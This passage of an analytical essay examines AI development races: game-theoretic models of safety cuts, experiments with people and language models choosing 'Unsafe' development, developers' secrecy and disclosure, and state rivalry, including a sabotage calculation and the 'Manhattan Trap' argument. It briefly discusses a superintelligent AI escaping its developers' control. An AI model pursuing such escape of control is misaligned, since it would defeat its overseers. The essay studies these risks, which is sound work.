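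Each team in the model also chooses its safety level only once. Real developers can start out careful and drop a test when a rival announces a release date, or promise to stay careful for as long as the others do. The paper suggests that teams might reach the equilibrium through a series of small safety cuts, each in response to another team's, but its mathematics covers only the equilibrium, not how long a team could resist making cuts.

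Finally, every team in the model feels the same enmity towards every other, though an American company might mind losing to another American company much less than losing to a Chinese one. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends mainly on the runner-up's enmity towards it. If the gap is 0.2 and the runner-up's enmity is 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. If the runner-up's enmity is 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, even if all the other teams are friendly. A hostile enough team in third place could have the same effect. Reducing one close rival's enmity may therefore improve safety more than persuading several distant rivals to leave the race.

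### Losing the option to pause

A leader in this model can always gain a little more safety by giving up a little more of its lead. But many real precautions can't be taken in small amounts. For example, completing half of a six-month programme to make a system controllable may add very little safety.

Bostrom warned that openness could leave the leading developer no time to pause. His concern also covered safety methods that limit a system's performance.

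A leading developer can delay its work once and still come first if the delay is shorter than its lead. With an eight-month lead, for example, it can spend six months on tests. But a permanent slowdown eventually uses up any lead unless rivals accept the same slowdown. A method that makes all of a developer's later work 20 per cent slower uses up a six-month lead in two and a half years, after which the developer falls behind.

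By public measures, the leading AI developers of 2026 were only about four months apart, so any one of them that paused development alone for six months of safety work would have expected to be overtaken. This would have been true even if all its rivals were conscientious, because a careful rival working at its usual pace would still overtake a leader that had paused.

One close rival is enough to remove the leader's option to pause, and a leader with more rivals is more likely to have a close one. Suppose that each rival is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 24 months behind, independently of the rest. The leader can pause for six months and stay ahead only if every rival is more than six months behind. The chance of that is 75 per cent with one rival, 42 per cent with three and 8 per cent with nine.

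### One careless developer is enough

Some dangers require only a single developer to go ahead. If *N* developers each have the ability to release a system that they ought not to release, and each does so with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Developers | *p* = 1% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 19% | 51% |
| 3 | 3% | 27% | 66% |
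| 5 | 5% | 41% | 83% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 97% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | 99.9% |

Nobody in this calculation is racing. The developers ignore one another completely, and the danger still grows with their number.

The formula assumes that developers' decisions are independent, and they probably aren't. Developers hire from the same small group of researchers, read the same papers and may rely on the same outside testers. If they all made the same decision every time, a *p* of 10 per cent would mean a risk of 10 per cent however many there were. If their decisions were only partly correlated, the risk would fall in between. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a faulty test leads all ten developers to go ahead, and that otherwise each goes ahead independently with a probability of about 5.3 per cent. Each developer still goes ahead 10 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one does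 is 45 per cent instead of 65.

The table also assumes that *p* stays the same as developers join. If rivals make one another more careless, as in most versions of the Armstrong model, *p* rises with *N* and the table understates the danger. But an eleventh developer would probably differ from the first ten. It may be more reckless because it is behind, but its system may also be too weak for that to matter much. This is another reason to count only developers close enough to the frontier to do serious harm.

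In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect in a model with many rounds. Teams develop AI either safely or unsafely. Unsafe teams work *s* times as fast (*s* is now a speed, not a safety level), but they risk losing everything in a setback. Over time, teams copy whatever has worked best for others.

When the final prize is near and large, everyone would do better if all teams were safe, as long as the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is how many times as fast a team goes when unsafe. But with two teams, safe behaviour spreads only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If *s* is 1.5, those limits are 33 and 78 per cent. The range between them is the paper's "dilemma zone", where all teams would prefer a safe race but end up in an unsafe one.

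Adding teams leaves the lower limit unchanged but raises the upper one, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team, which then wins. Applying the same copying rule to larger races gives an upper limit of about 88 per cent for three teams and 94 per cent for five. With five teams, hardly any risk of a setback is high enough to keep them careful.

The result is different if the prize is a long way off and teams earn most of their money along the way. Safe teams, and teams that are safe until a rival isn't, then do best over a wide range of conditions. More teams still widen the dilemma zone, but the problem in this case is often that teams are more cautious than is best for them as a group. A takeoff that lasts years, with large revenues from each generation of models, looks a little more like this case than a short race to a single prize does. But setbacks in the main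 version of the model hurt only the careless team, so that version is a better guide to failed products than to shared catastrophes.

### What people did in a small AI race

These models describe what calculating teams would do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of the many-round race on people. They paired participants recruited online, and each person played a company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half.

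Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player who had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. A winner could then have a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the proportion of the winner's choices that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the pair's group. Losers kept what they had earned.

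Players have a strong temptation to choose Unsafe even at the highest maximum. Two players who choose Safe for nine rounds get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, it wins outright and gets 110.4 points, with a 10 per cent chance of losing them, so its expected score is about 99. Its rival gets 8.6.

The main analysis covers 338 people. They chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. This eight-point difference is a little uncertain, because the researchers added the 10 per cent group later and it contained a far larger share of South Africans than the others. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but people weren't. They had also expected people who took more risks in a separate gambling task to choose Unsafe more often, but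 found no sign of this.

The rival's last move did predict an Unsafe choice. In one of the main regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. But the researchers looked for this pattern after their predictions had failed. When they used the type of analysis they had preregistered, which allows each pair its own general level of risk-taking, the effect was less than half as large as in the comparable later analysis and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of what looks like retaliation may come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks.

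The evidence for the claim in the title is even weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often, but the effect was barely significant and disappeared when the analysis left out players' first moves. Among players who had themselves chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who had fallen behind were slightly less likely to choose it again. The data are more consistent with the idea that people copy a rival's recklessness than with the idea that falling behind makes them reckless.

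Every game had exactly two players, so the experiment can't show what a third would change. Nobody developed alone, so it also can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to having a rival at all. People might have chosen Unsafe more than half the time just because it paid more in every round.

### Language models with up to four rivals

Only one of these experiments had more than two players, and it used AI models in place of people. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), language models played the same game, first in pairs and then in groups of three, four and five. In the larger groups, copies of the same model ran every company.

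In pairs, the models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano chose it 17 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 5 did so 33 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83 per cent. People chose it 56 per cent of the time, but individuals were spread over almost the whole range, while each model stayed within a narrow part of it.

Two small OpenAI models played the larger games, with 180 races and 6,120 decisions in all:

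| Players in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model's share of Unsafe choices rises steadily with the number of rivals. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe only about 55 per cent of the time in pairs, but those games were a separate set of runs, which Pham and colleagues don't treat as a matched comparison. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that one extra rival made the model choose Unsafe far more often.

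They also warn against reading the table as the effect of group size alone. Larger groups also had longer instructions, longer lists of opponents and different payoffs. In each round the players share a fixed benefit of 4 points, and every Safe player loses 1 point. If everyone plays Safe, each player gains 0.33 points with three players, breaks even with four, and loses 0.2 with five. A model that became less careful in a larger group might have been responding to the lower payoff for caution rather than to the extra rival. With ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk, chance could also explain some of the differences.

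It isn't clear how well the models followed the game. A different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 685 questions about it. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out a player's new position correctly only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. The wording of the instructions also had a much larger effect than the number of rivals. Unsafe choices rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points when the instructions described a company's executive as a risk-taker instead of someone very cautious. Because one sentence can change the results that much, the experiment is weak evidence of how a board of directors would react to a fourth competitor.

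### When competition rewards safety

In all the games so far, caution only slows a developer down. In most industries, it can also benefit a firm. Airlines and drug companies compete hard, but one that became known for causing customers' deaths would not gain from having saved time on tests.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, sets out why companies normally invest in safety. Customers pay more for products they trust. Accidents damage a company's reputation, lead to lawsuits and can bring burdensome regulation on the whole industry. Drug companies, like AI developers, gain from being early. According to the paper, they don't race to the bottom because regulation, liability and the market make them bear more of the cost of their failures, which raises the lowest level of safety that any of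 them can get away with.

A small change to the Armstrong model can account for buyers who value safety. Suppose their demand makes up for half the speed a team loses by taking precautions, so that the team's score is *c* − *s*/2. With µ at 1, an enmity of 0.5 and five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 20 per cent. If demand makes up for 60 per cent of the lost speed, the chance falls to zero.

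Competition may give customers this power. A company can switch suppliers after a bad accident if it has five models to choose from, but if only one is on sale, it must use that model or go without. Askell and colleagues note that a developer able to shut out all later competitors would probably have weaker market reasons to act responsibly, though it would still have some. The benefit of more choice presumably shrinks quickly. Once customers have a second supplier to switch to, a tenth adds hardly anything, but each new developer raises the chance that at least one is careless.

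They doubted that the usual incentives were strong enough for AI. Buyers can't easily tell how safe a model is, and its developer may not know either. Much of the harm would also fall on people who didn't buy the product. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars in 2018 over a possible brake fault, the danger was to drivers and also to pedestrians, who don't choose which cars other people buy. Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition, which has a similar problem, because a company that pays for safeguards against misuse may never earn the money back.

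Liability is weakest for the worst accidents. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can lose at most a tenth of that amount, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no working courts to hold it liable. So competition for customers should reduce the failures that customers notice, such as invented facts or leaked data, much more than it reduces rare disasters. A developer can have an excellent record on everyday failures while taking large risks of a disaster.

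Askell and colleagues chose to focus on pessimistic cases in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Being first may not bring that advantage, since later entrants in other markets often do better by learning from the leader's mistakes. A developer with little to gain from being first has little reason to skip tests.

The length of the takeoff also affects how much customers and courts can restrain a developer. If one system suddenly gives its owner the equivalent of many years of ordinary progress, the owner no longer depends on customers, and lawsuits come too late. In a takeoff that lasts several years, weaker systems will probably cause smaller accidents first, which gives buyers, insurers and courts a chance to respond before the most dangerous systems exist. They may still respond too late if the systems improve quickly. For example, by the time a three-year lawsuit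 over a model ends, its developer may have replaced that model six times.

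## What developers disclose when they fear a rival's response

The Armstrong model fixes in advance how much the teams know about one another. Real developers partly control what their rivals know, because they choose which results to publish, which models to show and what to claim about models that nobody else can test. In making these choices, a developer that worries about its rivals will consider how they might respond.

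### What an announcement does to rivals

A developer's announcement can show rivals that something is possible, which settles their doubts about whether to try it. It can reveal how to do it, which saves them work. It can alarm them, or their investors and governments, into spending more. Or it can convince them that they are too far behind to catch up, in which case they may slow down or give up.

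The early history of the atomic bomb separates these effects unusually well. The historian David Holloway describes the Soviet side in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). In October 1941 a Soviet agent passed on a secret British report, which concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb and that Britain could build one in two or three years. The Soviet government did nothing with the report. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap because the spies' material seemed too good. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942, but in May 1945 its leaders were still asking for only 400 more people. After Hiroshima, Stalin turned the project into a crash programme, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, including the uranium miners.

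The Soviet government had known for nearly four years that a bomb was probably possible, and roughly how to make one, before it committed itself. Hiroshima added little about the method, but nobody could dismiss it as a trap. The war had also just ended, which freed people and money. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the stolen information, but more slowly.

Even a paper that looks academic can help a rival take an important step. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, published a way to calculate critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it. Two Soviet physicists used the paper to estimate that a bomb would need 10 kilograms of material, close to the estimate of 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) in the secret British report.

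As a form of disclosure, releasing an AI model is closer to the bombing of Hiroshima than to the British report, because rivals can test the model themselves instead of taking anyone's word for what it can do.

### Silence, publication and exaggeration

A developer gains most from silence when rivals don't yet suspect that a method works and could copy it quickly once they knew. It gains from publishing when rivals are about to find the method anyway, or when it is behind and has little to protect. Bostrom says that openness, besides helping with recruitment, lets managers compare their own research with outside standards and brings the organisation prestige by showing what it has done.

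Exaggerating its capabilities helps a developer if the claim discourages rivals more than it alarms them. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) write in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the Soviet leadership hoped the United States would think itself hopelessly behind and give way. Instead, the United States started building missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

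The bluff failed because the United States believed it and had the resources to respond. A small company that believed a similar claim might leave the race, but a rich one would probably speed up. AI developers have little room to exaggerate about models that customers can use, but more room with models they haven't released.

Developers can also reveal a secret by ceasing to publish. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, looked through some recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He had helped discover that uranium can split without an outside trigger, so he knew how active the field had been. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build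 one too.

Suppose Flyorov had thought there was a 20 per cent chance of a secret Western project before he opened the journals. Suppose also that the articles would disappear 90 per cent of the time if there was a project, and 10 per cent of the time if there wasn't, perhaps because the physicists had moved to other war work. Finding no articles should have raised his estimate to 69 per cent. He would have learned nothing from their absence if Western physicists had never published on fission.

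Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes how one group tried to restrict publication in the spring of 1939, and how physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete only more than a year later. By then readers around the world knew what research to expect, so the physicists' silence was conspicuous.

It isn't clear how much Flyorov's letter changed. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Stalin signed the September 1942 directive after receiving intelligence about German work on a bomb. Soviet spies had reported the British plans a year earlier. But Flyorov's inference was correct, and he was able to make it using only a library.

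An AI developer that suddenly stops publishing on one subject invites the same suspicion. Its silence is harder to interpret than the physicists' was, because it could also mean that the research failed or that the company's lawyers have become stricter. If most developers have already stopped publishing their methods, rivals learn very little when another one stops.

### How long a secret lasts

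The more rivals a developer has, the sooner one of them is likely to rediscover a method it keeps secret. Suppose each rival, working independently, would take 24 months on average and has the same chance of success every month. With *N* rivals, the first rediscovery comes after 24/*N* months on average, because the rivals' discovery rates add up, as in a patent race.

| Rivals | Average time until the first has the method | Average time until all have it | Chance that nobody has it after a year |
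|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months | 61% |
| 2 | 12 months | 36 months | 37% |
| 3 | 8 months | 44 months | 22% |
| 6 | 4 months | 59 months | 5% |
| 10 | 2.4 months | 70 months | 1% |

With six rivals, the developer can expect to have the method to itself for four months. But if each rival also keeps it secret, the slowest doesn't get it for almost five years. Secrecy can therefore hold back most of the field long after the developer loses its exclusive advantage.

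A developer may keep a method secret to preserve its exclusive use or to avoid speeding up its rivals. Publishing immediately gives up four months of exclusive use, while the six rivals each get the method 24 months earlier on average, a total of 144 months. As the number of rivals grows, the commercial reason for secrecy weakens, but publishing speeds up more of them. The total speedup no longer grows with the number of rivals if the first one to rediscover the method would publish it. All six would then have the method after four months anyway, so publishing now saves them a total of 24 months, the same as with a single rival.

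Now suppose the developer announces its result without explaining how it got there, and that knowing the result is possible halves each rival's search to 12 months. With one rival, the announcement shortens the developer's period of exclusivity by 12 months. With six, the reduction is only two months, and attracting investors or staff could easily make up for that. So developers with more rivals have more reason to announce their results. But they are also more likely to provoke a crash programme. If each rival has a 20 per cent chance of starting one in response, the chance that at least one does is 20 per cent with one rival and 74 per cent with six.

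Rivals don't search independently. If all six are waiting for the same new chips before they can try a method, they will find it at about the same time, so six rivals will hardly reduce how long the secret lasts more than one would. The times in the table's first column of times therefore probably fall too steeply as the number of rivals grows. The 24 months is only an example, and a different figure would change all the times in proportion.

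### When it is safer for rivals to know

Knowing how far a rival has got may matter more to a developer than knowing how it got there. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model the first kind of knowledge.

Two states compete to build a dangerous new technology. As in the Armstrong model, each has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The difference is that Emery-Xu and colleagues leave room for luck. A state whose performance is ahead by *d* wins with probability

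1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)),

where *m* is what they call the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if it is 6 and 98 per cent if it is 20. In the Armstrong model the better performer always wins, which corresponds to an infinite *m*.

That extreme is the easiest place to see what knowledge does. Let capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and let enmity be 0.9, so that a rival's success is nearly as bad as a disaster. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

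| Capabilities of the two states | Neither knows anything | Each knows only its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 and 0.72 | 20% | 62% | 100% |
| 1.22 and 0.22 | 20% | 36% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 20% | 49% | 49% |

Two states that learn they are equally matched drop every precaution, because the slightest edge decides the race. When the gap is large and public, the leader can take every precaution and still win. With these numbers, the good and bad effects of disclosure happen to cancel out on average.

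Luck, which matters more as *m* falls, makes equally matched states more cautious. Two states that know they are equal choose a safety level of 2/(0.9*m*), up to a maximum of 1. Their chance of disaster falls from 100 per cent without luck to 78 per cent when *m* is 10, 56 per cent when it is 5, and zero when it is 2, because cutting corners gives them less of an advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, with the same capabilities and enmity, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

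They also find that a race is never more dangerous when states don't know even their own capability than when each knows only its own. A state that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to gamble. This is hard to use as advice because a developer that has tested its own systems already knows the results.

The model has only two states. The gap between the top two developers tends to be smaller when there are more developers, so disclosure is then more likely to reveal a close race.

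Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version, closer to a gradual takeoff, in which the loser's precautions count too. If they count as much as the winner's, the 20 per cent in the table rises to 56 per cent, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

Announcements can also change what rivals believe about *m*. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and nobody knew how much an extra year's work would achieve. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and American spending rose until the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of national income in 1944. A developer that announces the finish is near gives its rivals a similar reason to think small leads now matter.

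The paper's historical cases support its model less well than they seem to. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat Khrushchev's missile claims as a race with private information and a large apparent gap, and the launch of Sputnik as one with public information and a small gap. But both happened in October 1957 between the same two countries, and both times the United States thought it was behind and sped up. South Africa is a more useful case. It built six nuclear weapons in secret between the 1970s and 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own, whereas an open test might have provoked a much stronger reaction.

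### Models and methods that companies withheld

AI companies may withhold information or restrict access to a model because they don't want to speed up their rivals, want to protect their income, or fear that customers will misuse the model. A company can have all of these motives at once, and they often lead to the same decision, but they require it to withhold different things. To protect its income, a company needs to hide its methods while advertising its results. To avoid speeding up rivals, it should hide impressive results as well. If it fears misuse, it has to restrict access to the model, but it can talk about what the model does.

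Anthropic's handling of Claude in 2022 is the clearest case of a developer not wanting to speed up its rivals. The company trained the first version of the model that spring and used it for safety research without releasing it. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it began to deploy Claude after the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk, and that it generally doesn't publish research on improving capabilities because it doesn't want to speed up progress.

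By delaying Claude, Anthropic probably lost attention and customers to OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT in November 2022. That loss makes Anthropic's explanation more credible than an executive's statement that he would slow down if everyone else did. But Anthropic gave the explanation afterwards, in an essay meant to present its strategy in a good light, and nobody in the summer of 2022 knew how popular a chatbot would be.

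The delay can't have kept such a model's abilities secret for long, because OpenAI demonstrated them publicly within the year. But the delay may have postponed Google's alarmed response by a few months.

In an online discussion of the essay *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter reported that an Anthropic employee had said the company aimed to stay near the front of the race but not lead it, to avoid speeding it up. The commenter objected that Claude seemed to be ahead of every public model when it came out. The employee's remark is second-hand, and in the essay Anthropic promised only to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. Whatever the policy was, a Claude model overtook GPT-4 for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in early 2024.

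OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published in the same month as Anthropic's essay, describes what GPT-4 can do but omits the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the data and the training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications", without saying how much weight each had. Publishing the results while withholding the method fits commercial secrecy best. The results showed rivals that a much better model was possible, and a company mainly worried about speeding them up would have wanted to hide that. Still, withholding the method slows rivals down whatever the motive.

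Anthropic handled Claude Mythos Preview differently in April 2026, when it advertised the model's hacking ability but at first gave access only to partners who were fixing bugs. The restriction looks like concern about misuse, since criminals could use the same ability to break into systems. Rivals could still learn from the announcement that such a model was possible.

The restriction also had a commercial benefit, because a rival can't train its model on the answers of a model it can't use. So even when a company is sincerely concerned about misuse, outsiders can't assume this is its only reason for a restriction.

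The event that leads a company to end its secrecy may reveal more about its motive than the reason it gave at the start. A company that feared speeding up rivals no longer has that reason once they have caught up, which is when Anthropic says it released Claude. A company that feared misuse would be expected to wait until its safeguards work or the partners have fixed the bugs, even if a rival has already released something similar.

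### What silence costs

When a developer stays silent, its rivals have to guess at its progress and may overestimate it. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would get there first. But when the German armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what he needed for a bomb, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the physicists weren't serious. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that he had seen an estimate that about 1,000 people worked on the entire German project. Albert Einstein, who had warned the American government about a German bomb, later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail.

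To calm a rival, a developer has to provide evidence that the rival can check. Germany could hardly have reassured anyone by announcing that it had no serious bomb project, because an enemy with a large project would have said the same thing. Beria distrusted the British report even though it was true.

The more rivals keep their progress secret, the less sure a developer can be that it leads. If it thinks each rival has a 10 per cent chance of secretly having a better model, it can be fairly confident of its lead over a single rival. With six rivals, the chance that at least one is ahead rises to 47 per cent, assuming the chances are independent, and a developer that believes this will be reluctant to spend months on extra tests.

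Governments and independent researchers also lose when developers disclose less. Bostrom argued that openness about capabilities would help outsiders forecast the dangers and prepare for them. He also thought outside scrutiny might help safety work more than capabilities work. A developer that overestimates its model's abilities will soon see the model fail at a task, but one that overestimates the model's safety may get no warning until there is a serious accident.

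A developer may have a selfish reason to keep its own government in the dark. Bostrom pointed out that a government which can see exactly when and where a breakthrough is happening will find it easier to take control of the project. So the developer with the most important results may have the most to lose from revealing them. (States that fear an attack on their projects have a further reason for secrecy.)

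### Telling some people some things

Developers can share some kinds of information and withhold others. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) distinguished technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as a developer's goals, forecasts and the members of its ethics board. Openness about strategy can build trust without giving rivals much to copy. She thought papers were less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to reconstruct a working system from a paper alone. For code, she suggested releasing the part that defines a system's goals but not the part that makes it good at achieving them.

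That division is less clear for today's language models, whose behaviour depends largely on training data and human feedback and can't simply be read from a stated objective. But developers could follow the same principle by publishing the rules they want a model to obey and test results showing whether it does.

Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques unambiguously good, provided that it doesn't reveal too much else, but in practice it often will. Anthropic discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This method made models safer and also much more useful to customers, and researchers still argued about whether it "really" counted as safety research. A developer that published every safety finding of this kind would also help its rivals build better products. Similarly, a developer that warns that its model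 can break into computer networks reveals to every rival that such a model is possible.

Developers could give sensitive details to auditors instead of the public. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that it planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. An auditor can tell a government whether a system passed its tests without revealing to rivals how the developer built it. An auditor that inspects several developers can also apply the same standard to all of them.

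But the same auditor then holds several competitors' secrets, so a single leak could do more harm than a leak from any one competitor. Governments and rivals also have to trust that the developer showed the auditor its best model. Krakovna noted that it is difficult to verify how much of its technical information an organisation is sharing.

The auditor would also have to be careful about what its silence reveals. Suppose it promises to announce whenever the leading developer is more than a year ahead, so that the leader can slow down safely and the others can stop taking risks. Every developer would then learn from a month without an announcement that the race is close, which is when Emery-Xu and colleagues' model predicts they will take the greatest risks. The auditor could avoid giving that signal by reporting only whether each developer meets a safety standard, not how the developers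 compare.

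## How a lead can provoke a rival state

When a developer in one country pulls ahead, other governments may fear permanent domination by that country as well as lost sales. A state that expects to be dominated has a reason to use spying, sabotage or force while it still can.

The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why such a state may fight even when both sides would prefer a deal. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Today the first state would win 60 per cent of the time, so it can expect 50 from a war and its rival can expect 30. Both would do better with a 60–40 split. But in two years the rival will be strong enough to win 90 per cent of the time. A war will then be worth nothing to the first state, so the rival could break the deal and demand everything. The rival may sincerely promise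 not to, but nothing will force it to keep that promise, so the first state fights now. Fearon called this a commitment problem.

The states in this example understand each other, but conflict can also grow out of uncertainty about intentions, as Robert Jervis described in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A state arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel less safe and arm in response, and everyone ends up less secure. Jervis thought the problem was mildest when defence is easier than attack and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. With frontier AI, it is hard to tell the two apart. Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to fix software bugs, but an attacker could use the same skill to exploit them, and nobody can tell from outside a data centre which purpose its chips are serving.

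### Acting now or waiting

For example, a state that is behind in AI might put its loss from a rival's dominance at 100. Sabotaging the rival's project would have a 50% chance of stopping it, but would bring the state a loss of 20, mostly because of the risk of retaliation.

| Chance that the project leads to dominance | Expected loss from doing nothing | Expected loss from acting now |
|---|---|---|
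| 20% | 20 | 30 |
| 40% | 40 | 40 |
| 60% | 60 | 50 |

The state should act if it puts the chance of dominance above 40 per cent. If it loses only 2 by running a covert operation, the operation is worth trying when that chance is above 4 per cent, so states will probably spy and hack long before they consider bombing. If acting would mean a loss of more than 50, as it might if there were a risk of nuclear war, the state should never act.

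Uncertainty about a rival's AI project can prevent an attack or cause one. Suppose a state would attack if it saw a 50 per cent chance that the project was about to succeed, but not if it saw a 30 per cent chance. At 30 per cent, it does nothing even when the project is about to succeed, and better intelligence would lead it to attack in those cases. At 50 per cent, it attacks although the project is harmless half the time, and better intelligence would prevent attacks on harmless projects. Openness about a project therefore reassures a state that already expects it to succeed, but may alarm one that wasn't paying much attention.

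The state could also wait for more information. Suppose it puts the chance at 50 per cent and will learn the truth in a year. Acting now has an expected loss of 45. If sabotage would still work 40 per cent of the time in a year, waiting has an expected loss of 40, because there is a 50 per cent chance the state will learn that it has no need to act. If the rival's improving defences would cut sabotage's success rate to 25 per cent by then, waiting has an expected loss of 47.5, so acting now is better. A gradual takeoff probably leaves more time to wait, unless the rival uses that time to protect its project.

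States have sometimes attacked a rival's nuclear programme and sometimes chosen not to. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then pursued a secret uranium enrichment programme. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans have called for a government crash programme to beat China to building artificial superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind this proposal also make it extremely dangerous.

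The case for racing assumes that the first state with superintelligence would gain a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It also assumes that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman ask what else would follow if both assumptions were true, without defending either.

China would see an American project to build superintelligence as a threat to its existence and might attack it before completion. An attack that led to full nuclear retaliation would be as bad for China as losing the race, but its leaders might expect a limited attack, by hacking or conventional weapons, not to escalate. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a significant risk of such a war. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no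 race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but the project's energy use, supply chains and staff would be hard to conceal. Or China might think it had a good enough chance of winning, which would require a race so close that nobody had time for precautions.

Losing control of the system would also be more dangerous under these assumptions, because an AI that could defeat every military could defeat the one that built it. The AI would probably have to improve extremely fast to gain such a lead before others caught up, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. And if the developers did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. They could use it to end democracy, even in a country that had raced to protect its democracy from a foreign power.

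Katzke and Futerman accept that a state might still rationally build superintelligence. In their example, the United States is about to develop it and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. The United States goes ahead because it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control. The example leaves out the risk of war. If finishing the project also had a 15 per cent chance of provoking an equally bad war, the total risk of building would rise to 23.5 per cent. That is higher than the 20 per cent risk of holding back, so the United States would do better to hold back.

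They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. With the payoffs they use as an illustration, a state gets:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both states hold back and one in which both race. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. That threshold is low, but it depends on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, the threshold would be 50 per cent. Above 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman choose a low number because they think a lone racer still risks war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. Someone who thinks these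 risks are small could accept their reasoning and still want to race.

The argument also applies less well to a gradual takeoff. Katzke and Futerman think a leader is unlikely to gain a decisive military advantage through steady improvement, because its advances would spread to other countries and its rivals would see the danger early enough to interfere. Rivals then have less reason to panic, though they also have more time to act.

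They may also be too hopeful that inspectors could verify an agreement. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and not integrated with the economy, but in 2026 the most capable American models came from companies that sold AI to millions of customers. A government with no secret military project might struggle to prove that it had none.

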